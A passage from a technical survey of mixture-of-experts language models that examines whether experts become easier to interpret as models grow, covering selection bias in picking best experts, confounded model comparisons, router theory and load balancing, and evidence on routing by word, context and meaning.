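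The table shows how the measures shift under an even load, although no expert's meaning changes. The last column uses the same 80%/10% label throughout, tested at the expert's natural frequency.

| Model | Selected per token | Raw overlap by chance | Corrected score if half coincide | Highest possible divergence | F1 of the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
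| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256 | 3.1% | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 | 1.8% | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

### Picking the best of thousands

Many studies search a model for the expert that best fits a concept and report that expert's score. This favours models with more experts and more layers. Suppose an expert unrelated to the concept has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test by luck. Mixtral 8x7B has 8 × 32 = 256 experts, so the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.999^{256}$, or 23%. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 × 48 = 6,144 experts, and the chance is 99.8%. In DeepSeek-V3, about 15 experts would pass by luck on average.

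This effect could have influenced Herbst and colleagues' comparison of neurons. For each of 58 concepts, they trained simple classifiers on the neurons of every expert in every layer and reported the best result. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while the dense model OLMo-7B has only 32 feed-forward networks, one per layer. Scores for sparser models are also noisier, because fewer test tokens reach each expert. The researchers started with 5,000 tokens per concept, kept those that reached the expert, and held back a quarter for scoring. If tokens are spread evenly across experts, that leaves about 310 test tokens per expert in Mixtral but about 80 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

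The filtering can also skew the ratio of positive to negative examples. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95 without using the neurons. Luck is unlikely to explain the near-perfect scores of many experts, but these effects could account for part of the reported trend towards cleaner neurons in sparser models.

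The main control is to choose the expert on one half of the data and score it on the other half. Zhou and colleagues did this with neurons, selecting them on one half of their documents and checking them on the other. An expert chosen because of a lucky score on the first half will then usually get an ordinary score on the second. Testing on held-out data is not enough if the same data is also used to choose the expert.

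Splitting the data removes the effect of luck, but a model with more experts still has more chances to contain a highly interpretable one. Containing one may be a real property of the model, but it doesn't mean that the model's typical expert is more interpretable. To compare typical experts, researchers can report the scores of all experts, or they can repeatedly draw the same number of experts at random from each model and average the best score from each draw.

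### What "scale" mixes together

Even a perfect measure would not show why two models differ. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 differ in at least seven ways that could affect routing, according to their developers' reports:

| Dimension | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 6.9 billion | 671 billion |
| Routed experts per layer | 64 | 256 |
| Routing sparsity | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Routed layers | 16 | 58 |
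| Training tokens | about 5 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Load balancing | penalty in the training objective | adjustable bias per expert, plus a small penalty |
| Post-training | supervised and preference tuning | supervised tuning and reinforcement learning |

Adding more released models does not solve the problem. Olson and colleagues studied six, from DeepSeek-V2-Lite at 15.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 at 671 billion. With seven possible causes and six models, many explanations would fit the results perfectly. The two Mixtral models are the closest match, since both select 2 of 8 experts, but the larger one is also deeper and Mistral has not published their training data. The reasoning models also received a differently worded prompt. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

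Researchers can isolate some of these factors by comparing checkpoints of a single model. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance in three fully open model families and compared the rankings between successive checkpoints. The median correlation was 0.84–0.94 during pre-training and above 0.99 between stages of post-training. Post-training may therefore be a minor factor, at least in small models. It could matter more in a model like DeepSeek-R1, which went through extensive reinforcement learning.

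### What a controlled series would look like

In a controlled series, researchers would train models that differ in one dimension at a time, with the same data and several random seeds for each. They would then apply the same tests to every model. A few studies do this at small scale. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) includes two models, each with 418 million total and 82 million active parameters. One runs 2 of 64 experts on each token, and the other runs 4 of 128 experts that are half the size. Any difference between them comes from how finely the design divides the experts, since size and sparsity are the same.

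Some dimensions cannot be varied alone. For example, changing routing sparsity also changes the number of active or total expert parameters. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) handles this with two comparisons. The first doubles both the active and total number of experts and halves their width, which keeps sparsity and both parameter counts fixed. The second doubles only the number of active experts. The best training settings hardly changed in the first comparison but shifted in the second, so the study attributes the shift to sparsity. A similar pair of comparisons could test whether sparsity makes experts easier to label.

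*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports one experiment that directly measured how accurately experts could be described as their number increased from 10 to 50. It used reward models, which score the answers of other models. Accuracy rose up to 30 experts and then levelled off. The result comes from a single run, and the experts handle whole prompts instead of tokens.

The nearest thing to a series across sizes is the set of seven models in *FLAME-MoE* (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025), which range from 100 million to 10.3 billion total parameters. They share the same data source, balancing method and expert counts. Each token runs through 8 of 64 experts, two of which are shared. However, the largest model also has twice as many layers as the smallest, eight times the width and five times the training tokens. In the first routed layer, the experts most often selected together were chosen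 together more often in the larger models, while the last layer looked similar at every size. Kang and colleagues did not test whether experts in the larger models were easier to label.

### The MoE Routing Testbed

Natural text has no agreed answer to which expert should receive which token, so Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a setting that does in *MoE Routing Testbed*. They trained models on equal amounts of Wikipedia in eight languages, chosen for their different scripts: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The basic model has 270 million parameters and a single layer that runs 4 of its 32 experts on each token, so each language could have its own four.

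Falke and colleagues built a reference router that enforces this division. Digits, punctuation and names occur in every language, so they trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token. The router sends the half of the tokens with the most confident correct guesses to their language's four experts and lets the model route the rest freely. This produced better predictions than any learned router they tested, while forcing every token into its language's group produced the worst predictions.

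Two measures then describe a learned router. If expert $i$ receives $n_i$ language-specific tokens, of which $n_{i,d}$ are in language $d$, then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_d \frac{n_{i,d}}{n_i}, \qquad \text{utilization} = \sum_i \min\!\left(f_i, \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where $f_i$ is the share of all routed tokens that goes to expert $i$. Purity is 1 if every expert handles a single language and 1/8 if every expert receives all languages equally. Utilization is 1 under an even load and 0.5 if half of the experts share all the work.

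Across 98 configurations, the most important factor was the amount of text over which training balanced the load across experts. Balancing within one sequence forces the router to spread German tokens over all 32 experts, so purity can rise only if utilization falls. Balancing over 64 sequences lets both be high. The choice among four balancing methods made little difference. Dropping tokens when an expert was full, a common way to save time in training, prevented specialization.

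Two released models with identical architectures could therefore differ in specialization because of a training setting that developers often don't report. Average purity across layers could also differ between a shallow and a deep model because of depth alone. In a version with four routed layers, purity was low in the first layer and higher in the last than in any of the single-layer models.

Falke and colleagues also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of ordinary text. Balancing over more sequences again improved predictions, especially on specialized material such as mathematics, although utilization stayed at about 0.96. They attribute the improvement to greater specialization. But ordinary text has no reference division, so they could not measure purity, and the evidence for specialization at this size is indirect.

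High purity in the testbed is also a much weaker property than concept alignment. The scripts differ so much that a router could achieve high purity from individual tokens alone, and "Thai" is far broader than the concepts that single experts are supposed to represent. The design also gives each language four experts, which could all do the same work.

Extending any of these experiments to hundreds of billions of parameters would be expensive. Training the largest FLAME-MoE model took 560 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on similar chips, roughly 5,000 times as many. A controlled series would need several models of that size.

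## Why might size change what an expert stands for?

Without a controlled series of large models, predictions about the effect of size rest on theory, which can support either answer. Sparse routing might reduce the need to store features in superposition, so experts in larger, sparser models should be easier to interpret. But a model may have so many features that each expert still has to handle thousands. A router's only input is also the hidden state, so what an expert receives depends on how training arranged the hidden states.

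### Does sparse routing reduce superposition?

All features in a dense layer share the same dimensions, so any two can interfere. Features that a mixture-of-experts layer sends to different experts can't interfere inside those experts. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested whether this makes experts represent features more cleanly, using networks small enough to measure every feature.

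The input $x$ is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each feature is usually absent (zero) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network must compress the list and then reconstruct it. Expert $e$ has $m$ dimensions and does this with a matrix $W^e$ and a bias $b^e$:

$$h^e = W^e x, \qquad \hat{x}^e = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top h^e + b^e\big)$$

Column $i$ of $W^e$ is the direction that the expert gives to feature $i$. The column's length is near 1 if the expert stores the feature and near 0 if it does not, so the sum of the squared lengths, $\|W^e\|_F^2$, roughly counts the stored features. The number of features per dimension in the whole network, with $k$ selected experts, is then

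$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m}$$

where $p_e$ is how often expert $e$ runs. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

In the main comparison, every network had 100 features to store and 20 dimensions in total:

| Network | Dimensions per expert | Selected per input | Routing sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | – |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 20% |
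| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 25% |

The dense network had the most features per dimension. This number fell as the number of experts rose, and the mixture-of-experts networks stayed close to one feature per dimension. But they reconstructed their input less accurately than the dense network at every level of feature sparsity. Their loss was higher by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

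Routing sparsity barely changes down the table, so this result is about having more and narrower experts, not sparser routing. The formula may also contribute to the trend, because Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ both as a frequency of use and as an average router weight. Frequencies add up to $k$, so the formula would be a plain average. But router weights add up to 1, so dividing by $k$ would lower the score of the 10-expert and 20-expert networks regardless of what they had learned.

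They did vary routing sparsity in even smaller networks, with two or three features and one expert selected per input. Features generally shared dimensions less as experts were added, but each new expert also added dimensions. Three experts with two dimensions each have six dimensions for three features, so the extra dimensions alone could explain the result.

"Monosemantic" also has a narrower meaning in this work than in most of the literature. It means that a feature's direction does not overlap with others. It does not mean that a single neuron tracks the feature or that the expert stores only one feature. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with 100 features and 10 experts of 10 dimensions, to see how features were divided between experts. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 stored no feature cleanly, 387 stored one, 138 two and 14 three or more.

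An expert with one clean feature ran on 9.6% of all inputs. It ran on 67% of inputs where its feature was the only one present, but only 18% of inputs where it appeared among others. So ordinary inputs containing the feature usually went to a different expert. Experts and features matched more closely when the experimenters set the router's starting weights so that each expert began with its own group of features, but 335 of 1,000 experts still had no clean feature.

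Unlike real language models, these networks have no attention, no successive layers and no related features. Most of the analysis of specialization also assumes that only one expert runs at a time, so the inputs that select an expert form a single cone around certain directions. When several experts run, as in all the large models, those inputs form a union of cones. Chaudhari and colleagues caution that the idea of an expert "occupying" a feature may not carry over to this case.

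Real models show a similar trend for neurons. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons were noticeably less clean in Mixtral 8x7B, which runs 25% of its experts, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. Neurons were also cleaner in OLMoE than in the dense OLMo-7B, which has a similar total number of parameters, so total size alone is unlikely to be the cause. Herbst and colleagues expect models to become more monosemantic as the industry moves towards sparser routing. Measuring neurons in DeepSeek-V3, which runs 3.1% of its experts, would test that prediction. However, the concern about picking the best of many experts applies here too, and an expert with clean neurons is not necessarily monosemantic as a whole.

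### How many features must each expert serve?

*DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which introduced the design that DeepSeek-V3 descends from, starts from the concern that when a layer has few experts, the tokens that reach each one are likely to cover diverse kinds of knowledge. If a layer has $F$ features and $N$ experts, and $c$ experts serve each feature, the average expert serves $cF/N$ features.

Suppose that a layer has a million features and that one expert serves each:

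| Model | Routed experts per layer | Features per expert |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | about 15,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | about 3,900 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | about 1,100 |
| Monet | 262,144 | about 4 |

The figure of one million features is an assumption. It has some basis in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), for which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Excluding features that never became active in a sample of ten million tokens leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million. Researchers choose in advance how many features an autoencoder can learn, so these figures do not show how many the model has, but Templeton and colleagues consider even their largest set incomplete. A million may be too low for a large model and is probably far too high for a small one. Monet's figure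 also makes it look better than it should, because its experts share their halves.

The argument is a good reason to doubt that any standard model has experts with one narrow feature each, but it does not show that the problem is worse in larger models. If the number of features stays fixed, each expert has fewer to represent as models gain experts. This happened in the image classifiers of *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, where the number of classes stayed at 1,000. DeepSeek-V3 has four times as many experts per layer as OLMoE, so it has more features per expert only if it has more than four times as many features, and nobody knows whether it does.

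The count also assumes that every layer must process every feature. But attention and shared experts process some of them, and different layers could handle different features. If DeepSeek-V3's 14,848 routed experts divided a million features between them, each would have about 67. The same division in Kimi K3 would give each expert about 12.

A more important weakness of the counting argument is that it limits how narrow a typical expert's concept can be, but not how coherent. An expert with thousands of features can still have an accurate label if the features belong together. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for monuments and tourist attractions in general. An expert that handled both, along with features for thousands of other landmarks, would accurately be labeled a landmark expert.

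There is some reason to expect this kind of grouping. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 of the autoencoder's features were active on an average token. If 300 features were active in DeepSeek-V3, and each were assigned at random to one of 256 experts, eight arbitrary experts would cover about nine of them, and even the best eight would cover only about 35. To process most of its active features, a layer would therefore have to group features that often occur together, or store the same feature in several experts.

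Of those two solutions, grouping makes an expert easier to label because its features are more coherent, while duplication makes it harder because each expert serves more features. If eight experts served each feature, a DeepSeek-V3 expert would serve about 31,000 features.

Meaning could also lie in combinations of experts. *DeepSeekMoE* splits each expert into four smaller ones and selects four times as many. Splitting 16 experts this way raises the number of possible combinations from 120 (2 of 16 selected) to 4,426,165,368 (8 of 64 selected). DeepSeek-V3 has about 410 trillion possible combinations per layer. A layer could therefore represent each of a million features with a distinct combination, even if no single expert could be labeled on its own.

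Chaudhari and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every possible set of active features has a dedicated expert, so features don't need to overlap. With 100 features, this takes 4,950 experts if at most two features are active at once, and about 75 million if at most five are. Superposition is therefore avoidable in principle, but only with an impractical number of experts.

Finer experts may at least reduce the need to spread load evenly across experts, a requirement that prevents any expert from serving only a rare concept. When Falke and colleagues split the experts in their small models more finely, keeping total and active size constant, the models that predicted best used their experts less evenly. It is unclear whether developers of large models could relax balancing in the same way, because uneven use also wastes hardware.

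### What can a linear router tell apart?

So far the argument has treated features as if a designer could assign them to experts. In practice the router assigns tokens, and it can only use differences that appear in their hidden states. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, worked out what follows from this. (They are a different group from the one that measured unequal expert use in OLMoE.)

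Let $R$ be the matrix whose rows are the router's vectors, so that $Rh$ lists the scores of all experts for hidden state $h$. Their Proposition 1 states that for any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$\|Rh_a - Rh_b\| \;\le\; \|R\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_a - h_b)\| \;+\; \|R(I-\Pi)(h_a - h_b)\|$$

$\Pi$ projects a vector onto the few directions where the hidden states are strongest. $\|R\Pi\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference in those directions. The last term covers all other directions and is small if the hidden states have only small components along them. The proof splits $h_a - h_b$ into these two parts, applies the router to each and uses the triangle inequality.

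If two hidden states are close in the main directions, their scores must therefore be close. But two hidden states with close scores can be far apart. For example, if hidden states have three numbers and every router vector has a zero in third place, then (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) get identical scores. When a router has fewer experts than its hidden state has numbers, some directions must have no effect on the scores. Kimi K3's router turns 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, so it has at least 6,272 independent directions of this kind.

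Wang and colleagues checked the relationship in the middle layers of five models, using pairs of tokens from web text. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some tokens with different hidden states. The inequality sets only an upper limit on the difference in scores, and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite the actual differences were far below it.

Similar scores can also lead to different experts being selected, because a tiny change can reverse a near-tie. Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping only the strongest 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in the hidden states. The highest-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. A label may therefore fit the tokens for which an expert ranks first much better than those for which the expert is barely selected.

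Proposition 1 allows for concept-aligned experts. If the model represents a concept as a direction in its hidden states, a router vector can point that way. But hidden states can also be close because two tokens share a grammatical role, or because the model is about to predict the same word after both. Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding experts is at least as hard as understanding hidden states. They base this partly on tests with mathematics questions and prompts.

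### What does load balancing hide from the router?

Proposition 2 concerns whatever all tokens have in common. Write each hidden state as $h_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and the individual parts $\xi_t$ average to zero. Wang and colleagues considered a simplified balancing penalty that compares each expert's average router probability over $T$ tokens with an equal share, $1/N$:

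$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}(Rh_t)_i - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2$$

When scores are small, an expert's probability is roughly $1/N$, plus $1/N$ times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. Averaging over tokens then cancels the individual parts and leaves only the effect of $\mu$. With $e_i$ for the router's vector for expert $i$, and $\bar{s}$ for the average of $e_i \cdot \mu$ over the experts,

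$$L \approx \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(e_i \cdot \mu - \bar{s})^2$$

The penalty approaches zero only if the shared part adds the same amount to every expert's score and so doesn't affect which experts win. For example, suppose a layer has two experts and the shared part is $\mu = (3, 0)$. With router vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the shared part adds 3 to the first expert's score and nothing to the second's, so the first wins nearly every token. With (1, 1) and (1, −1), it adds 3 to both, so the second coordinate decides which expert wins. Differences between tokens in the first coordinate then can't affect the choice either, because they change both scores equally.

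Real training only partly follows this pattern. The proof assumes small scores, and balancing competes with the main goal of predicting text, so Wang and colleagues expect routers to weaken the shared direction but not eliminate it.

Removing what all tokens share could help experts specialize, because what remains distinguishes the tokens from one another. But what they share depends on the text over which training balances the load. If a batch contains only chemistry text, "chemistry" is part of $\mu$, and the penalty pushes the router to ignore it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be why balancing over small batches destroys specialization. It would also fit Falke and colleagues' finding that balancing within a single sequence pushes the router to spread each language over all the experts.

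Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magnitude*, designed a router that removes shared content when it scores experts. Each expert's score depends on how much better the expert matches the token than it matches a running average of hidden states. They trained models with 777 million and 2.58 billion total parameters and eight experts per layer. For each part of speech, they measured how concentrated its tokens were, from 0 if they were spread evenly over the experts to 1 if all went to the same one. Tokens were more concentrated with the new router than with a standard one for all 14 parts of speech they plotted.

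Much of that gain may come from other changes to the router. When Xiros and colleagues kept the new design but replaced the running average with zeros, scores fell only from 0.28 to 0.21 for adverbs and hardly at all for nouns. They also report that subtracting the average reduced the number of dimensions that hold half the variance from about 105 to 20. This reduction is hard to explain as the removal of a shared background. Subtracting one fixed vector from every token does not change how tokens vary around their mean, and removing a dominant direction should normally spread the remaining variance over more dimensions.

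### Do more layers make experts clearer?

Large models have many more routed layers than small ones, and deeper layers might be expected to have more abstract and therefore more recognisable experts. Wang and colleagues' measurements show why this need not happen. They ran 16 sequences of web text through two models and recorded, at each layer, how much of the hidden states' total squared length lay along the single strongest direction. With $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ for the strengths of all directions in order, that share is

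$$\frac{s_1^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

A high value means that the tokens of a sequence have much in common.

In gpt-oss-20b, the share rose with depth, so tokens became more alike. After layer 11, however, their router outputs did not become significantly more similar. The router's vectors had become less sensitive to the shared direction, as Proposition 2 predicts. In the deeper layers of such a model, routing depends on the smaller differences that remain between tokens, and these may not match concepts a person would choose.

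In Arcee's Trinity-Mini-Base, hidden states did not grow more alike with depth, and the router showed no sign of suppressing a shared direction. OpenAI's model used AdamW, a standard method for updating weights, and a balancing penalty, while Arcee's used Muon, a newer update method, and balanced the load without a penalty. These differences in training could explain why suppression was unnecessary in Arcee's model. If one expert has a constant advantage, adjusting a bias on its score can cancel that advantage without changing what the router responds to.

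| | gpt-oss-20b | Trinity-Mini-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Update method | AdamW | Muon |
| Balancing penalty | yes | no |
| Tokens more alike with depth | yes | no |
| Router suppresses the shared direction | yes | no |

Comparing two models that differ in so many ways can't show which difference matters. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight are a better pair because they have the same architecture. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which was trained with AdamW and a balancing penalty, shows signs of suppression, while Moonlight, which was trained with Muon and no penalty, does not. But the two models differ in both update method and balancing, so this comparison can't separate their effects. In a same-architecture comparison at a single layer, the angles between hidden states were distributed similarly under both update methods. The hidden states differed mainly in length, which ranged from about 25 to 35 with AdamW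 and from 12 to 14 with Muon.

Dense models also tend to have more similar hidden states in deeper layers. The exception among those Wang and colleagues tested was Google's Gemma 3, which rescales the vector both before and after each sub-layer, so the placement of this rescaling may matter too. DeepSeek-V3 balances the load across its experts mainly through a bias but adds a small penalty, so it is not clear which of the two patterns to expect in its 58 routed layers.

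### Can training produce one expert per concept?

The architecture allows a neat division of labour between experts. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) proved that a one-layer model can give each task its own expert. They define a task as a set of sentence templates, such as "… is in …", and a table of facts to fill them. One attention head records the template and another records the subject, such as "Paris". The router uses only the template to pick the task's expert, which then looks up the answer. If a task has $n$ templates of at most $L$ words and fewer than $M$ facts, its expert needs at most $nL + M$ neurons. For a task with five 12-word templates and 200 facts, the expert would need fewer than 300 neurons.

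Nandakumar and colleagues trained one-layer models on sentences built from a public database of facts. With 20 tasks and 7 experts, training on prediction alone left each task spread over several experts, and so did adding a balancing penalty. Tasks matched experts clearly only when a further objective specified which expert the router should use for each task. Accuracy was similar under all three objectives, so training on prediction did little to favor the readable arrangement.

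A weaker form of this guidance works in larger models. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) describes an objective that pushes texts from different domains towards different experts, in models with up to 15 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active. At each of four late checkpoints, the largest model scored higher on average than a standard one, whether the researchers divided the text into 3 domains or 49. The 49-domain version scored slightly higher than the 3-domain version, at 36.69 points against 36.36. Treating every document as its own domain was too fine a division, because it also pushed similar documents towards different experts.

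Training can therefore make experts more distinct without lowering performance, at least at 15 billion parameters. But someone has to choose the domains in advance, and 49 domains are far coarser than the concepts in the counting argument.

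## Do larger models route by word, by position or by meaning?

Routing does not appear to depend more on word identity or position as models grow. The clearest reports of routing by word come from models of 4 to 16 billion parameters, and most tests on larger models show that context clearly influences routing. However, only one set of tests includes models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the effects measured were small.

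A token's hidden state contains information about the token itself, its position in the text and, through attention, the surrounding words. The router can respond to any of these. If it responded only to the token itself, a list of tokens would completely describe an expert's inputs, but no expert could correspond to a concept that depends on context, such as the financial sense of "bank".

### Early reports of routing by word

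In *ST-MoE* (2022), Google researchers traced tokens through a trained model with 4.1 billion parameters, much smaller than the project's largest, which has 269 billion. The model's encoder reads a text with gaps, and its decoder fills them in. Each has six routed layers, with 32 experts per layer.

Some encoder experts specialized by kind of word rather than by topic, receiving mainly punctuation, verbs, proper names, numbers, or articles and conjunctions. The researchers selected these examples, and many other experts had no clear theme. The decoder's experts did not specialize noticeably. For the markers that stand for gaps, the published entropies are equivalent to an even spread over about 3 to 9 experts in each encoder layer, but about 30 of the 32 in each decoder layer. The researchers suspected that this difference arose because training balanced the decoder's load over much smaller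 groups of tokens, with a larger share of gap markers.

In a multilingual version of the model, one expert received both "for" and the French "pour", and no expert specialized in a language. Each balancing group contained text in only a few languages, which pushed the router to spread every language over all the experts. Falke and colleagues later saw the same effect in their testbed.

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) tests whether Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters, routes text by topic. It measures how often each expert ran on different kinds of text in the first, middle and last layers. The frequencies were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems. Word forms seemed to matter more than topic. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert,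 and so did the tokens for indentation, especially in the first and last layers. However, Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, so even a router that responded to topics would have to send many topics to each expert.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made the strongest claim in *OpenMoE*. They trained models of 650 million, 8 billion and 34 billion parameters and concluded that routing depends mainly on the token ID, the number that identifies a word piece in the model's vocabulary, and hardly at all on context. The piece "ed" went overwhelmingly to a few experts, whatever word it ended. Related words tended to share an expert: "have", "has" and "had" were among the top tokens for one, and "can", "will" and "would" among those for another. One expert appeared to specialise in code and mathematics because it favoured "=" and line breaks, which are common in both.

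Routing also settled early. Partway through training the 8-billion-parameter model, Xue and colleagues cut the share of code in the data and changed the training objective. The tokens "ed" and "an" still went to almost the same experts. They suggest that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending the token elsewhere raises the loss, so training sends it back to the original expert. The intermediate versions they released are 200 billion tokens apart, so routing may have changed a lot before the first of them.

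Even if a token always goes to the same expert, how that expert processes it can change. Zhou and colleagues found that in OpenMoE and two other model families, the importance of individual neurons kept shifting during pre-training, while the ranking of whole experts was comparatively stable.

Xue and colleagues also examined two models from other developers. DeepSeekMoE, with 16 billion parameters, routed by token in the same way, but Mixtral did not. They thought Mistral had probably built Mixtral from a trained dense model, which would mean that its experts started out alike and its hidden states already reflected meaning. Whatever the reason, Mixtral was the largest model in the comparison, so routing by word did not increase with size in this comparison.

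### The same word in different contexts

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) objected in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* that the OpenMoE plots show where "ed" usually goes, but not how much its routing varies from one sentence to another. They also pointed out that the plots came from a single layer, although Xue and colleagues had noticed no significant differences between layers.

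To separate the effect of a word from that of its context, Hayashi and colleagues analysed 851 complete programs that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote from a single prompt asking for a sorting function in C. The model has 40 layers and selects 8 of 256 experts in each. They aligned the programs and compared the experts selected at matching places, counting two programs as the same if they compiled to identical instructions. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of the selections. Random selections would have a similarity of about 0.016.

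| Layer | Same token, same program | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 34 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

In layer 0, the same token in two different programs shares between six and seven of its eight experts, while two different tokens share about one and a half. In layer 20, the same token shares about five, and two different tokens share about two and a half.

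Hayashi and colleagues conclude that word identity dominates near the input and context dominates in the middle layers. Their numbers support the claim about early layers better than the claim about middle layers. Even in layer 20, two occurrences of the same token share almost twice as many experts as two different tokens do. But every program was an attempt at the same task, so the contexts were far more alike than a sentence about rivers and a sentence about finance would be. The comparison therefore probably understates how much context can change routing.

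A few frequently used experts also account for some of the overlap between different tokens. In layer 14, one expert ran on 67% of all tokens, which alone adds about 0.45 to the number of experts that two unrelated tokens share. If all 256 experts were used equally, together they would add only 0.25. This expert may be responding to C code in general, but a single-task experiment cannot show this.

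A smaller comparison isolates the effect of context better. Hayashi and colleagues took 20 pairs of programs that were identical up to a certain token and then diverged. They compared each pair step by step, at the same position in both programs. Where the tokens also matched, routing similarity fell from 0.58 just after the split to 0.29 after 200 steps, or from nearly six shared experts to between three and four. Since the token and its position were the same, the difference in routing must come from the preceding text. The size of the decline is less certain, because different tokens matched at different steps.

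Wang and colleagues, who derived the limits on what a linear router can tell apart, saw a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b. They placed "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context. The router chose mostly the same experts for the word in both contexts in the first layer, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. We would expect this if attention gradually adds context to the hidden state. It may also help explain why DeepSeek-V4 can choose experts by a fixed hash of the token in its first three routed layers. If learned routing in those layers would depend mostly on the token anyway, a rule based on the token alone loses less.

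Zhou and colleagues tested the influence of subject matter in six models of up to 35 billion parameters. For each subject, they identified the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, taking the router's weights into account. Different subjects shared some of these neurons partly because they shared common tokens. But when they looked only at tokens that occur in every subject, most of the difference between subjects remained. So the models use partly different neurons for the same token in, say, a medical text and code. This measure combines routing with activity inside the experts, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from the router.

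### Different words with the same meaning

Translations provide another test, because they keep the meaning and change nearly all the words. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran the same passages in English and 12 other languages through OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model with 42 billion parameters. They averaged the weights the router assigned to experts over each passage and measured how far each translation's average diverged from the English one.

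Divergence was generally high in the first and last layers and low in the middle, so passages in different languages used similar experts in the middle layers. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. OLMoE, trained mainly on English, showed it clearly only for languages it could partly process, such as French and Chinese. For Bambara, which none of the models understood well, divergence stayed high in every layer. Models answered questions about the same passages better in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. In OLMoE, the correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in all middle layers, while in gpt-oss-20b it was between −0.40 and −0.60.

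Bandarkar and colleagues also compared English medical and mathematical texts with general English text. Divergence was higher in the middle layers than in the early or late layers, although this pattern was weaker than the one across languages. This argues against the possibility that divergence between languages is low simply because the middle layers treat all text alike. These layers route different languages similarly but route different subjects differently, which neither word identity nor position readily explains. But an average over a passage captures its subject better than its exact meaning, so this is evidence of routing by broad topic, not by the narrow concepts that an interpretable expert might represent.

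Bandarkar and colleagues then tested whether the shared experts help the model. They found experts that ran much more often on English mathematics problems than on general text, and pushed the router towards them in the middle layers while the model solved problems in ten other languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they raised the router's scores for 22 experts by half a standard deviation. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in that model, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Steering towards medical experts raised accuracy on medical questions by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

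The paper gives two different results for Bengali mathematics in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Accuracy rises from 77.6% to 82.4% in its opening illustration, but only to 79.6% in the detailed results. On 250 problems, those are gains of 12 and 5 correct answers. Accuracy in Thai fell by 4.4 points in the same experiment, so the result for any one language means little.

The average gains are more convincing because they occurred in all three models and both subjects, and because steering outside the middle layers lowered performance. Random changes to the routing usually lowered it too. The gains suggest that experts identified only from English text are also useful in other languages. The effects are still small, though, and Bandarkar and colleagues had to adjust the selection threshold and steering strength for each model.

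### Position in the text

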